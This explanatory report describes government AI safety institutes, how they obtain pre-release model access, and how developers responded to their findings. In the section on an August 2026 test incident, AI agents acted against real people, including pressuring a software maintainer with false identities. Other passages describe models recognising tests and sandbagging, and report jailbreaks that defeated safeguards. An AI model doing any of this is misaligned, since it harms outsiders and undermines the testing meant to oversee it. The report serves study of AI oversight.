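# The influence of AI safety institutes on AI developers and on one another

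## What AI safety institutes are and what counts as influence

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Britain and the United States opened the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such bodies. Most institutes have no power to compel developers, the companies that train the most capable models. A developer can decline to share a model, disregard a test result, or release a product that an institute considers dangerous. Institutes may still change what developers do, or they may mainly hold meetings that have little lasting effect. Judging which is true requires some agreement on what counts as influence and what would be evidence of it.

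### Frontier models and frontier risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, discuss virology and draft a letter without having been built for any one of those tasks. The declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* Under that definition, the threshold changes with every major release, so someone has to keep deciding which models meet it. In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 gave that job to the National Security Agency, which is to classify models using a secret benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), according to heise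 online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

Frontier risk is severe harm that such models could cause or enable, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. The concern rests partly on abilities that Britain's AI Security Institute measured over two years and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Models had overtaken PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. In cybersecurity, they had progressed from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to some that usually require ten years of experience. They finished hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. These figures are a year old and understate what models can do now. In 2026 the institute found that the length of the cyber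 tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

Harm can come from people who misuse a model or from the model itself. On misuse, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, on rogue actors' interest in AI for attack methods and biological weapons. As an example of harm from the model itself, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools, had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, they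 used it against real targets outside their task.

### Why governments built their own testers

A government that wants to know what a model can do can ask the developer or find out for itself. Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, told a Stanford symposium in 2024 that the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", and that policymakers who did not address it would keep being surprised. Two years into the institute's work, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described its purpose as "building scientific capability inside government".

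The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the public can use the model. Evaluators also test safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities would trigger which precautions. An evaluation can provide evidence that a model has reached one of those capabilities.

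Testing by agreement had two attractions over legislation. First, it could begin quickly. An institute could start as soon as it had staff, computers and a willing developer, while European lawmakers had to rework an advanced draft of their AI law when ChatGPT appeared. Second, it could reach developers in other countries. Every developer has a host state, the country whose law and government it answers to first, and for the majority of the most advanced models that state is the United States or China. British law has little power over an American company, but a British institute that the company finds useful may have more influence, as long as the company and its host state allow it.

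### A tester, a standards centre and a regulator

The ten members of the network are different kinds of organization, so they could influence others in different ways. The British and American bodies have changed their names repeatedly, so the safest labels are "the UK institute" and "the US institute".

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models but has no regulatory powers. It says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister dispersed that department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The parliamentary committee said that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not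 guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The institute has not asked to become a regulator, and wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

This arrangement depends on goodwill, as became plain in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed only after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. This dependence also gives an institute a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, and critics have long warned that industry could shape the institutes' agendas.

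The US institute is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, lists its tasks as making voluntary agreements with developers, helping with voluntary standards, and running unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Such a centre can affect companies it never tests if the industry adopts the methods it writes down. The centre must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, which is awkward because it is supposed to work closely with foreign institutes. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in early November 2026 it had no permanent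 leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The European Union's AI Office is a regulator with a safety unit, and it is the only one of the ten that can enforce a law, the EU's AI Act, against developers.

| Member | Opened or designated | Parent body | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | None |
| United States | November 2023 | Department of Commerce, through NIST | None |
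| European Union | January 2024 | European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Japan | 2024 | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | None |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, an existing publicly funded body | None |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT | None |
| France | January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | None |
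| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None |
| Kenya | Announced 2024 | Ministry responsible for the digital economy | None |

The institutes differ in ways the dates don't show. Singapore gave an existing centre a new role. Many members of Japan's institute, including leaders, work there part-time while keeping their jobs in industry. Australia and France joined the network before either had opened an institute.

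### What the new names signalled

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would leave bias and freedom of speech aside and concentrate on serious security risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The new name also suited a government that wanted to sound friendly to the industry and to a new administration in Washington. The institute's research changed less than its name. Its list of publications includes work on loss of control from August 2024, before the renaming, and from April and November 2025. It also published a study of how chatbots inform or misinform voters in September 2025.

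The American change of June 2025 was more sharply political. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though testing continued. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard the next day, read the move as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found the language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick promised both to hold companies to national security standards and to free them from limits imposed in the name of those standards.

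The American institute took its third name in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September President Trump declared "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI. In *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, Lawler (2026) connected the new label with fears in Washington and Silicon Valley that a public backlash would hold the technology back. By 12 October the UK institute was calling its partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and NIST's page uses the same name. The six duties listed there match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

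Changes in who directs the staff may matter more. Also on 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, two former officials said that staff had been asked to report there informally. Some critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being close to the president could bring the centre money and attention. The centre had also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance. NIST's news list includes a draft guide, listed under the centre's newest name, to measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

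### Convening and sustained coordination

Institutes do much of their work in meetings, which vary in what they produce. Convening means bringing parties together for a meeting or a declaration, with no required work afterwards. Sustained coordination means repeated joint work with assigned tasks, results that build on earlier ones, and follow-up on what the parties agreed. A practical test is whether specific parties have tasks and deadlines after the meeting ends.

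The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) announced itself in San Francisco with a statement that, taken alone, was a product of convening. The statement names four areas of work, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and gives no member a task or a deadline. Later work looks more like coordination. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network, by then renamed, completed its first guidance document on evaluation practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026. That document followed an earlier list of key practices and open questions. The UK and US institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model the next month, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

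An institute has influence when a developer or another institute acts differently than it would have without the first institute. Coordination of this sort can fall short of that. Ten institutes could meet monthly, divide up the work, and publish guidance that no evaluator follows. Convening sometimes leads to influence, when people who met at a summit later contact each other.

### Five grades of evidence

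Institutes have no agreed measure of their own success. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's institute, has acknowledged that ordinary performance indicators are hard to set in so fast a field. But the things institutes and ministers point to when they claim influence can be ranked by how much they cost the developer and how hard they are to explain without the institute. From weakest to strongest:

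1. Attendance: a developer comes to a meeting or signs a declaration.
2. Access: the developer gives the institute a model to test.
3. Repair: the developer changes a model or a safeguard after an institute's finding.
4. Restraint: the developer delays or restricts a release because of a finding.
5. Endurance: the practice survives a change of government or a commercial cost.

Attending requires little of a company and brings it good publicity. On 29 September 2026, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI, as Lawler reported. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

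Giving an institute access is a greater burden for a developer, because it takes up engineers' time, shares a valuable model outside the company and invites outsiders to find its faults. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI accepted that burden in May 2026, when they signed testing agreements with the US institute. But a developer can give access, receive a long list of problems and release the model unchanged, so access shows only that influence is possible.

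Repair, in which a developer fixes a flaw that an institute found, changes the product itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, but each counts as a repair only once a developer fixes it. In November 2024, the joint British and American test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) to draw out "answers that should have been prevented". That result does not show what Anthropic did about the weakness.

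The interests of institutes and developers diverge over restraint. A fix may take a few days of engineering, while a delay loses sales and gives rivals an opening. The UK institute's response to its own accident suggests what good evidence of restraint would look like. In August 2026 it published the incident, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of test design. On 1 October it reported that it had made the changes and resumed most testing. A developer's delay would be strong evidence at this grade if it also had a dated finding, a stated pause and conditions for ending the pause.

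Endurance, or how long a practice lasts, is separate from how deep the practice goes. Anthropic and OpenAI first agreed to American testing in 2024, under President Biden. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the Trump administration kept the agreements, renegotiated them to fit its own directives, and added the three new companies. The testing access lasted even though many had expected the institute to turn from safety to acceleration, but its terms changed. An institute's record should therefore include both the furthest it got with a developer and whether that lasted.

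The same ranking applies between institutes, with small changes. A peer may attend a workshop, share its results, adopt a method, act on another institute's finding, or keep doing so after the political climate changes. Several national institutes, including the American one, now use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations. This changes their daily practice, which is comparable to a developer's repair and much better evidence of influence than a shared communiqué.

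### Would the developer have acted anyway?

Every grade of influence is hard to establish, because influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the institute, and only the first can be observed. A developer that fixes a vulnerability after a government test may have already planned to fix it. It may have acted for a large customer, for the European regulator, or because a rival had just suffered an embarrassing leak. Developers also choose what to share, and a company that volunteers a model for testing might have fixed its faults anyway.

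Counting only the fixes made after a test can also understate an institute's influence. A company that expects a government test in March may fix problems in its model in February. The test then finds little, and the institute appears to have had no effect, even though the company made the fixes because it expected the test.

Dated records are the most useful evidence of influence. If an institute reported a flaw on the 9th and the developer changed the safeguard on the 13th, with no sign of earlier work on it, coincidence is unlikely. To check whether the change had any effect, the institute can run the same attack on the old and new versions and compare the success rates. An unplanned gap in testing can also serve as a rough experiment if researchers can compare the models that missed testing with similar ones that were tested.

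Statements against interest are more credible because the speaker has a reason not to make them. A company that admits an outside tester found what its own staff missed is more believable than a ministry praising its institute. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". That may well be true, but the government funds the institute and wants it to look worthwhile, so the claim needs records to support it. Motives are not always clear. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US institute more money and support, which could mean that it welcomes scrutiny, but could equally mean that it prefers one friendly federal tester to stricter rules from elsewhere.

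Suppose an institute hosts a meeting of twenty firms, and all twenty sign a declaration promising to publish safety frameworks. Six months later, five have done so. Four of them had drafted their frameworks before the meeting, so the meeting could have caused only the fifth to publish. If that firm had an even chance of publishing anyway, the meeting's expected influence is 0.5 additional published frameworks.

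Institute B signs up nobody, but it gets two weeks with one unreleased model. It finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards in eight attempts out of ten and reports it on the ninth day. The developer changes its filter on the thirteenth day, and on a retest the prompt works once in ten attempts. Without other evidence, a sceptic might put the chance that the developer would have caught the flaw before release at 60%, and so credit B with 0.4 of a fix. If the developer's log then shows that its safety team had already finished testing and approved the model, the sceptic might lower that chance to 10%, which raises B's credit to 0.9. The log more than doubles the credit B can reasonably claim, even though the fix is the same.

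On these numbers, B has better evidence of influence, even though it dealt with one firm and A dealt with twenty. B did not necessarily do more good. If the one firm that A influenced later holds back a dangerous model because its new framework requires it, A will have achieved far more than B did by getting one filter repaired. Somebody would have to go back to that firm a year or two after the meeting to find out.

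## Gaining access to models before release

The second institute in that example had two weeks with an unreleased model. An institute without legal powers gets such access only if the developer agrees. What its testers can learn depends heavily on the terms: which version of the model they receive, how long they have it, who sees the questions and answers, and whether they may publish.

### Building expertise first

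A developer has little reason to lend a valuable model to officials who know less about it than its own staff do. In June 2023 Britain's technology ministry had one AI researcher, the chair of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recalled in a post for the institute a year later. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* put the team at two dozen researchers in early 2024, with 22 partner organisations. By May 2024 the team had more than 30 technical researchers.

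Working with partners lets a new institute start work before it has hired many people. Its own staff take longer to find, but they can get security clearances and apply what they learn from one model to the next.

A government can also contribute knowledge of threats. To judge whether a capability matters, testers have to trace how someone could use it to cause harm. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) noted that this often requires highly sensitive information about particular attackers and methods. A company's researchers may know their model well but not know which obstacle stops most people who try to make a biological weapon.

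The institute's staff also write and review experiments and draft the structure of the report before a model arrives, so that they can begin testing on the first day. A developer about to release a product may not wait for them to design a test.

### The agreement and the version of the model

Institutes and developers usually sign a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intent that courts do not normally enforce. The two sides can change it easily, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But either side can also withdraw, and a new government can rewrite the terms. A law would be slower but could set minimum terms for every developer it covers, as the EU's does.

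Developers can most easily share the version of a model that the public will get. Testing this version shows whether its safeguards hold up against a determined user, but shows much less about what the model could do if someone bypassed them. To find that out, testers want a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. AISI asks for both versions, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

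*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a May 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that testers should have somewhat deeper access to a model than its users will. If testers with that access still cannot draw out a dangerous ability, that is stronger evidence that users will fail too. The post added that the risk of theft calls for even deeper access, because someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could do anything with it.

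Developers have a serious objection to giving an institute a model that refuses nothing. It is the most dangerous version they have, and sharing it creates another place from which it could leak or cause damage. Some accept the risk anyway. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* stated that developers "frequently" gave the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards.

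### Time, secrecy and the right to publish

In 2024 the UK institute was piloting three levels of testing. The first level was automated tests, which took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results were worrying, staff spent another one or two weeks on manual work, such as devising new attacks. The most thorough level could take several weeks and might include trials that measured how much a model helped human volunteers with a task.

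A company close to launch would like testing to end at the first level. One way around this conflict is to test an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but AISI acknowledged that defining that resemblance precisely was still an open scientific question. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists the US institute among evaluators that lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

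Both the developer and the institute have secrets to protect. The developer is handing over an unreleased product, so the UK institute gives each company and each test a code name and limits which staff can see the details. The institute needs a promise that the developer will not log the test questions, because a company that had them could train its next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats the two concerns as a single problem that any workable arrangement has to solve. However, if secrecy prevents a developer from seeing how the testers reached a result, it may doubt the result or struggle to fix a fault.

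Whether to publish test results is harder to settle. Publication lets outsiders hold the developer to account and gives rival companies and other governments a basis for comparison. But a developer will agree to testing more readily if bad results stay private, and a detailed report could help attackers. The UK institute at first published little about named models. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, it had issued two detailed evaluations and tested 22 models without naming them. In 2026 it published cyber evaluations that named Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US institute, by contrast, has stopped publishing its test reports.

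METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has negotiated a compromise that protects a company's trade secrets without giving the company a veto over the conclusions. For its first report on risks inside AI companies, METR (2026) gave each company a private report and let the company approve which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. The companies had no editorial control over the rest. A government institute could ask for the same terms.

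### The record from 2023 to 2026

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their new models before and after release. They set no deadline. The UK institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun pre-release testing, but in April Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe* reported that most leading developers had not yet given the institute models before release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* described a similar lack of access a few weeks later. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since.

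These accounts can all be true, because an institute can say that testing has begun once one company cooperates. By October 2024, the UK institute had carried out several pre-release tests.

In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The joint British and American tests of one model from each company followed in November and December. The written agreements appear to have helped, although both companies were already dealing with the British testers and might have allowed the tests anyway.

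The UK's AI Security Institute announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind on 11 December 2025, which expanded an existing collaboration. On 5 May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand AI-related harm.

On the same day, the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements. According to NIST, the agreements cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, joint research, and testing in classified environments. Specialists from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The US institute now had agreements with five companies, but not with Meta.

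NIST also announced that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total seems to include assessments made after release, and NIST did not break it down, so the number of pre-release tests could be much lower. The UK institute, which counts models rather than evaluations, had tested more than 30 by December 2025 and may have run several evaluations on each.

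### Why developers consent

One reason developers may grant access is that governments know things that companies do not. A developer worried about biological weapons or state-backed hackers cannot easily find out what intelligence agencies know about them, and the American agreements provide for classified testing. This motive is difficult to check because little information about classified work becomes public. It also cannot be the only motive, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let METR, a non-profit with no intelligence service behind it, test their internal models.

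Free expert testing would explain more of what developers have done. In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that developers kept working with it because its evaluations were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". The institute has an interest in saying so, but it does provide a service that companies would otherwise have to pay for. Across the 22 anonymous models, Raconteur reported 1.8 million attempts to defeat safeguards or get help with illicit tasks, and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. The service is also becoming more valuable. In July 2026 the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

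Companies may also want government testing to improve their reputations. Critics worry that they gain this benefit too easily. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argued that the US institute's evaluations may be rigorous but "are not independent of industry influence". If reputation were the main motive, companies should lose interest once the results embarrass them. In August 2026 the UK institute publicly linked Anthropic and OpenAI models to attacks on real people, and in September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both companies kept working with the institute after the August disclosure. But even bad publicity may help developers. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show how powerful the developers' new models were.

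Developers may also give access because they hope to avoid stricter rules. Axios pointed out that the American agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring models to be cleared before release. Three such agreements take more than a day to negotiate, so the reports cannot have prompted them, but the companies may have anticipated the proposal.

Voluntary testing has not held off legislation everywhere, if that is what developers hoped it would do. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law that will require independent audits from 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Cooperation may even make such laws easier to write. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot by AVERI, an auditing organisation that backed the Illinois bill, as a demonstration of how to give auditors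 secure access to non-public information. A company that has shown that outside access can work will also find it harder to persuade legislators that requiring it is impractical.

Of the four motives, free testing fits the evidence best. It explains why developers cooperate with METR and the UK institute, neither of which can regulate an American company, and it would explain why cooperation survived bad publicity. Fear of regulation probably matters too, especially in the United States, where the tester is part of the government that could impose the rules. A developer that only wants useful testing may well be willing to help an institute find faults but much less willing to delay a launch because of them.

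### Money, staff and leadership

The US institute is closer to the companies' own government, but its budget is only about an eighth of the UK institute's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the US institute's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The UK institute has more than twice that many technical staff alone.

Pay differs less between the UK and US institutes. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, while federal rules cap most American civil servants' salaries at a little under $200,000, which is close to the UK maximum after currency conversion. Leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much, so both institutes depend on people who are willing to earn less for a while.

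The difference in budgets affects the results as well as the number of tests. AI agents can often solve harder tasks when they have more computing power. An evaluator that caps computing to save money may therefore underestimate a model's abilities, as the UK institute warned in July. A well-funded attacker might exceed that cap. Jake Taylor, who established the US centre and now runs Axiomatic AI, wrote in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the capacity to check AI systems was not keeping up with their abilities. He called for public, standardised testing tools.

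The US institute has also had trouble keeping a director. In the spring of 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the post after four days. Chris Fall took over and was in charge when the May agreements came out, but by early November the institute again had no permanent director.

The institute still signed up three more companies despite this, so formal access does not seem to depend much on who is director. Informal access may suffer more. AISI found that good testing needs regular technical discussions with the people at the company who know the model best, including discussions of the company's own test results. Engineers will speak more freely to someone they have dealt with before and expect to still be there for the next model.

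### The August 2026 incident

A developer that gives an institute a model without its usual safeguards is trusting the institute to contain it. On 28 July 2026, the UK institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published the following month, states that the institute had run a test 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The report records 19 such actions, 17 by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

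In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it wrote that several cases had come close and that preventing harm had depended on human vigilance.

The institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. As a trusted partner, it could also switch off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. These were ordinary choices for a test of a model's full abilities. But the institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Mistakes in some of the tasks also led the agent to conclude that there was no permitted way to finish. The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk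 of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

The institute's staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm. The institute informed GitHub, the code-hosting site involved, contacted other affected parties, and planned an outside review by METR. The highest-risk cyber tests stayed paused for about two months while staff tightened security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. The institute had relied on detecting incidents after they happened. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, commented that relying on such detection "will not be enough", as quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

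The developers had good reasons to reconsider what they lent the institute, but they don't appear to have punished it. The institute wrote that it was still working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. In October, AISI (2026) published a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did and noted that Anthropic had done its own analysis.

The companies were in a weak position to complain. Taylor lists disclosures from that summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside parties during testing. Press coverage also tended to focus on the models, as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute had also published its own mistakes, which may have reassured its partners that it would not hide future ones. The outcome could have been very different if the accident had hurt somebody or a journalist had uncovered it first.

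During the pause, the institute could not run its most dangerous cyber tests on new models, and on 1 October it could resume most, but not all, of its work. The new controls restrict internet access, which makes tests safer but less like real attacks.

### When access becomes evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) argued that companies had promised to give outside evaluators access, and that the problem was how to make the results useful. A test that finds no danger is weak evidence of safety if it had little chance of detecting the danger.

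Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Testers with a few days and only the public version would detect the ability 40% of the time if it were there, and they never raise a false alarm. They find nothing. The chance that the model has the ability falls only to about 20%:

0.30 × 0.60 ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70) ≈ 0.20

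Now give the testers several weeks and a version without safeguards, so that they would detect the ability 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 4%:

0.30 × 0.10 ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 0.04

Both teams had access and reported finding no problems, but the public would have much more reason to rely on the second team's result. An outsider who knows only that a test took place cannot tell which kind it was. Even the second team's result would not guarantee that the model is safe, and AISI itself considered the science too young for an evaluation to certify that.

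Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that a model capable of deception could behave well when it detects a test and differently after release. More time with the same version would not necessarily help, since the model might behave well throughout. Apollo Research therefore argues for "white-box" access, which lets testers examine a model's internal workings as well as its output. In the August incident, the institute similarly could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought the situation was fictional.

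A model's reasoning trace, which it writes out before it answers, can also help testers. IAPS points out that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, comes from reading these traces. It also warns that competition may push developers towards designs that no longer reason in readable language. Testers may then find nothing useful to read in later models' traces.

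To produce good evidence, testers would therefore need access to the model with and without its safeguards, its reasoning traces and some view of its internal workings. They would also need the developer's own results, details of the safeguards planned for release, and enough time and computing power to test the model thoroughly. To judge risks inside a company, they would need to know how its staff use and supervise its strongest models. METR got some of this in 2026, when four companies gave it internal models, access to the models' reasoning and non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their agents. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about how they used AI.

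The American agreements provide for access to models before release, but NIST's announcement does not mention access to reasoning traces, a minimum testing period or a right to publish the results.

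## Getting developers to act on test results

An institute's test leads to changes only if someone at the company reads the result, believes it and decides that it is worth acting on. The public knows how companies respond only from a few cases that the companies or the institutes described in detail. In those cases, developers fixed weak safeguards, sometimes within a day, but when they held a model back, they gave reasons of their own.

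### From finding to fix

In July 2025 the US institute tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and uses software on a person's behalf, and found flaws in it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how two of them were found and fixed.

During a test, the institute decides what to look for, within the access it has. The American team had seen the product early and then attacked the released version, so the public was already using the flawed product. At first the testers thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker, and would have recorded the flaws as harmless if they had run out of time then. They kept working and found a way past those protections that succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other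 websites.

The institute then reports privately to the developer. Computer security researchers have long told a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public, so that the maker can fix it before attackers use it. In September 2025 AISI and Britain's cyber agency published a study of how far this practice suits AI safeguards. A private report can still fail if it reaches staff who cannot change the product, or if it leaves out what the developer needs to reproduce the problem.

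The developer alone decides how to respond to test results. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, but it could instead have watched for attacks, accepted the risk or withdrawn the product. A one-day repair to a product already on sale is an easy choice, but the decision is harder when a stricter safeguard would also block legitimate customers or when the repair would delay a launch.

For a retest, the developer has to supply the repaired version and the institute has to have people free to attack it. OpenAI described repeated retesting in its work with the UK institute, but for the US institute's two findings it reported only the fix, so outsiders have to take the company's word that the repair worked.

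The agreement between an institute and a developer usually determines who may publish. In this case, the developers wrote most of the record of how the institutes had influenced them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed the posts and referred readers to them for details. NIST (2025) did the same two weeks later, and credited the US institute's work with "concrete security improvements".

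### The safeguard repairs of 2025

The UK institute worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 its testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave them versions of the models with some protections removed, unreleased prototypes, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

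Anthropic let US CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that checks conversations for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of weakness that the testers found before and after release.

| Safeguards tested | Tester | Weaknesses reported | Developer's response |
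|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, product security | US institute | 2 | Fixed both within one business day |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK institute | More than a dozen | Changed the product, its enforcement of rules and its classifiers; gave no total of fixes |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | Both institutes | No total given | Patched some weaknesses, redesigned the system after one, and was still working on another |

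OpenAI received "more than a dozen" reports from the UK institute. The company wrote that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in enforcement and some to further training of its classifiers. The number of repairs could be smaller or larger than the number of reports. The institutes have not published their own count.

Anthropic's redesign is the best evidence in these accounts that an institute led a developer to change more than a detail. The testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of attack that works for many harmful requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that attack. This takes more work but should also stop related attacks that nobody has tried yet.

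OpenAI might have found some of these faults without the institute, since it had other outside partners and ran more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. But the UK testers could read the monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledged that some failures would have been much harder to find without these advantages. The institute is therefore more likely to have been the only outside party to find them, and criminals were less likely to find them soon. The institute may deserve much of the credit for the repairs, but the repairs may have prevented less harm than one would expect from their number.

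Both accounts come from companies that benefit from looking cooperative, though each admitted specific failures in its own products. OpenAI also reported that the UK institute judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before they finished. Neither company published success rates for the same attack before and after a repair.

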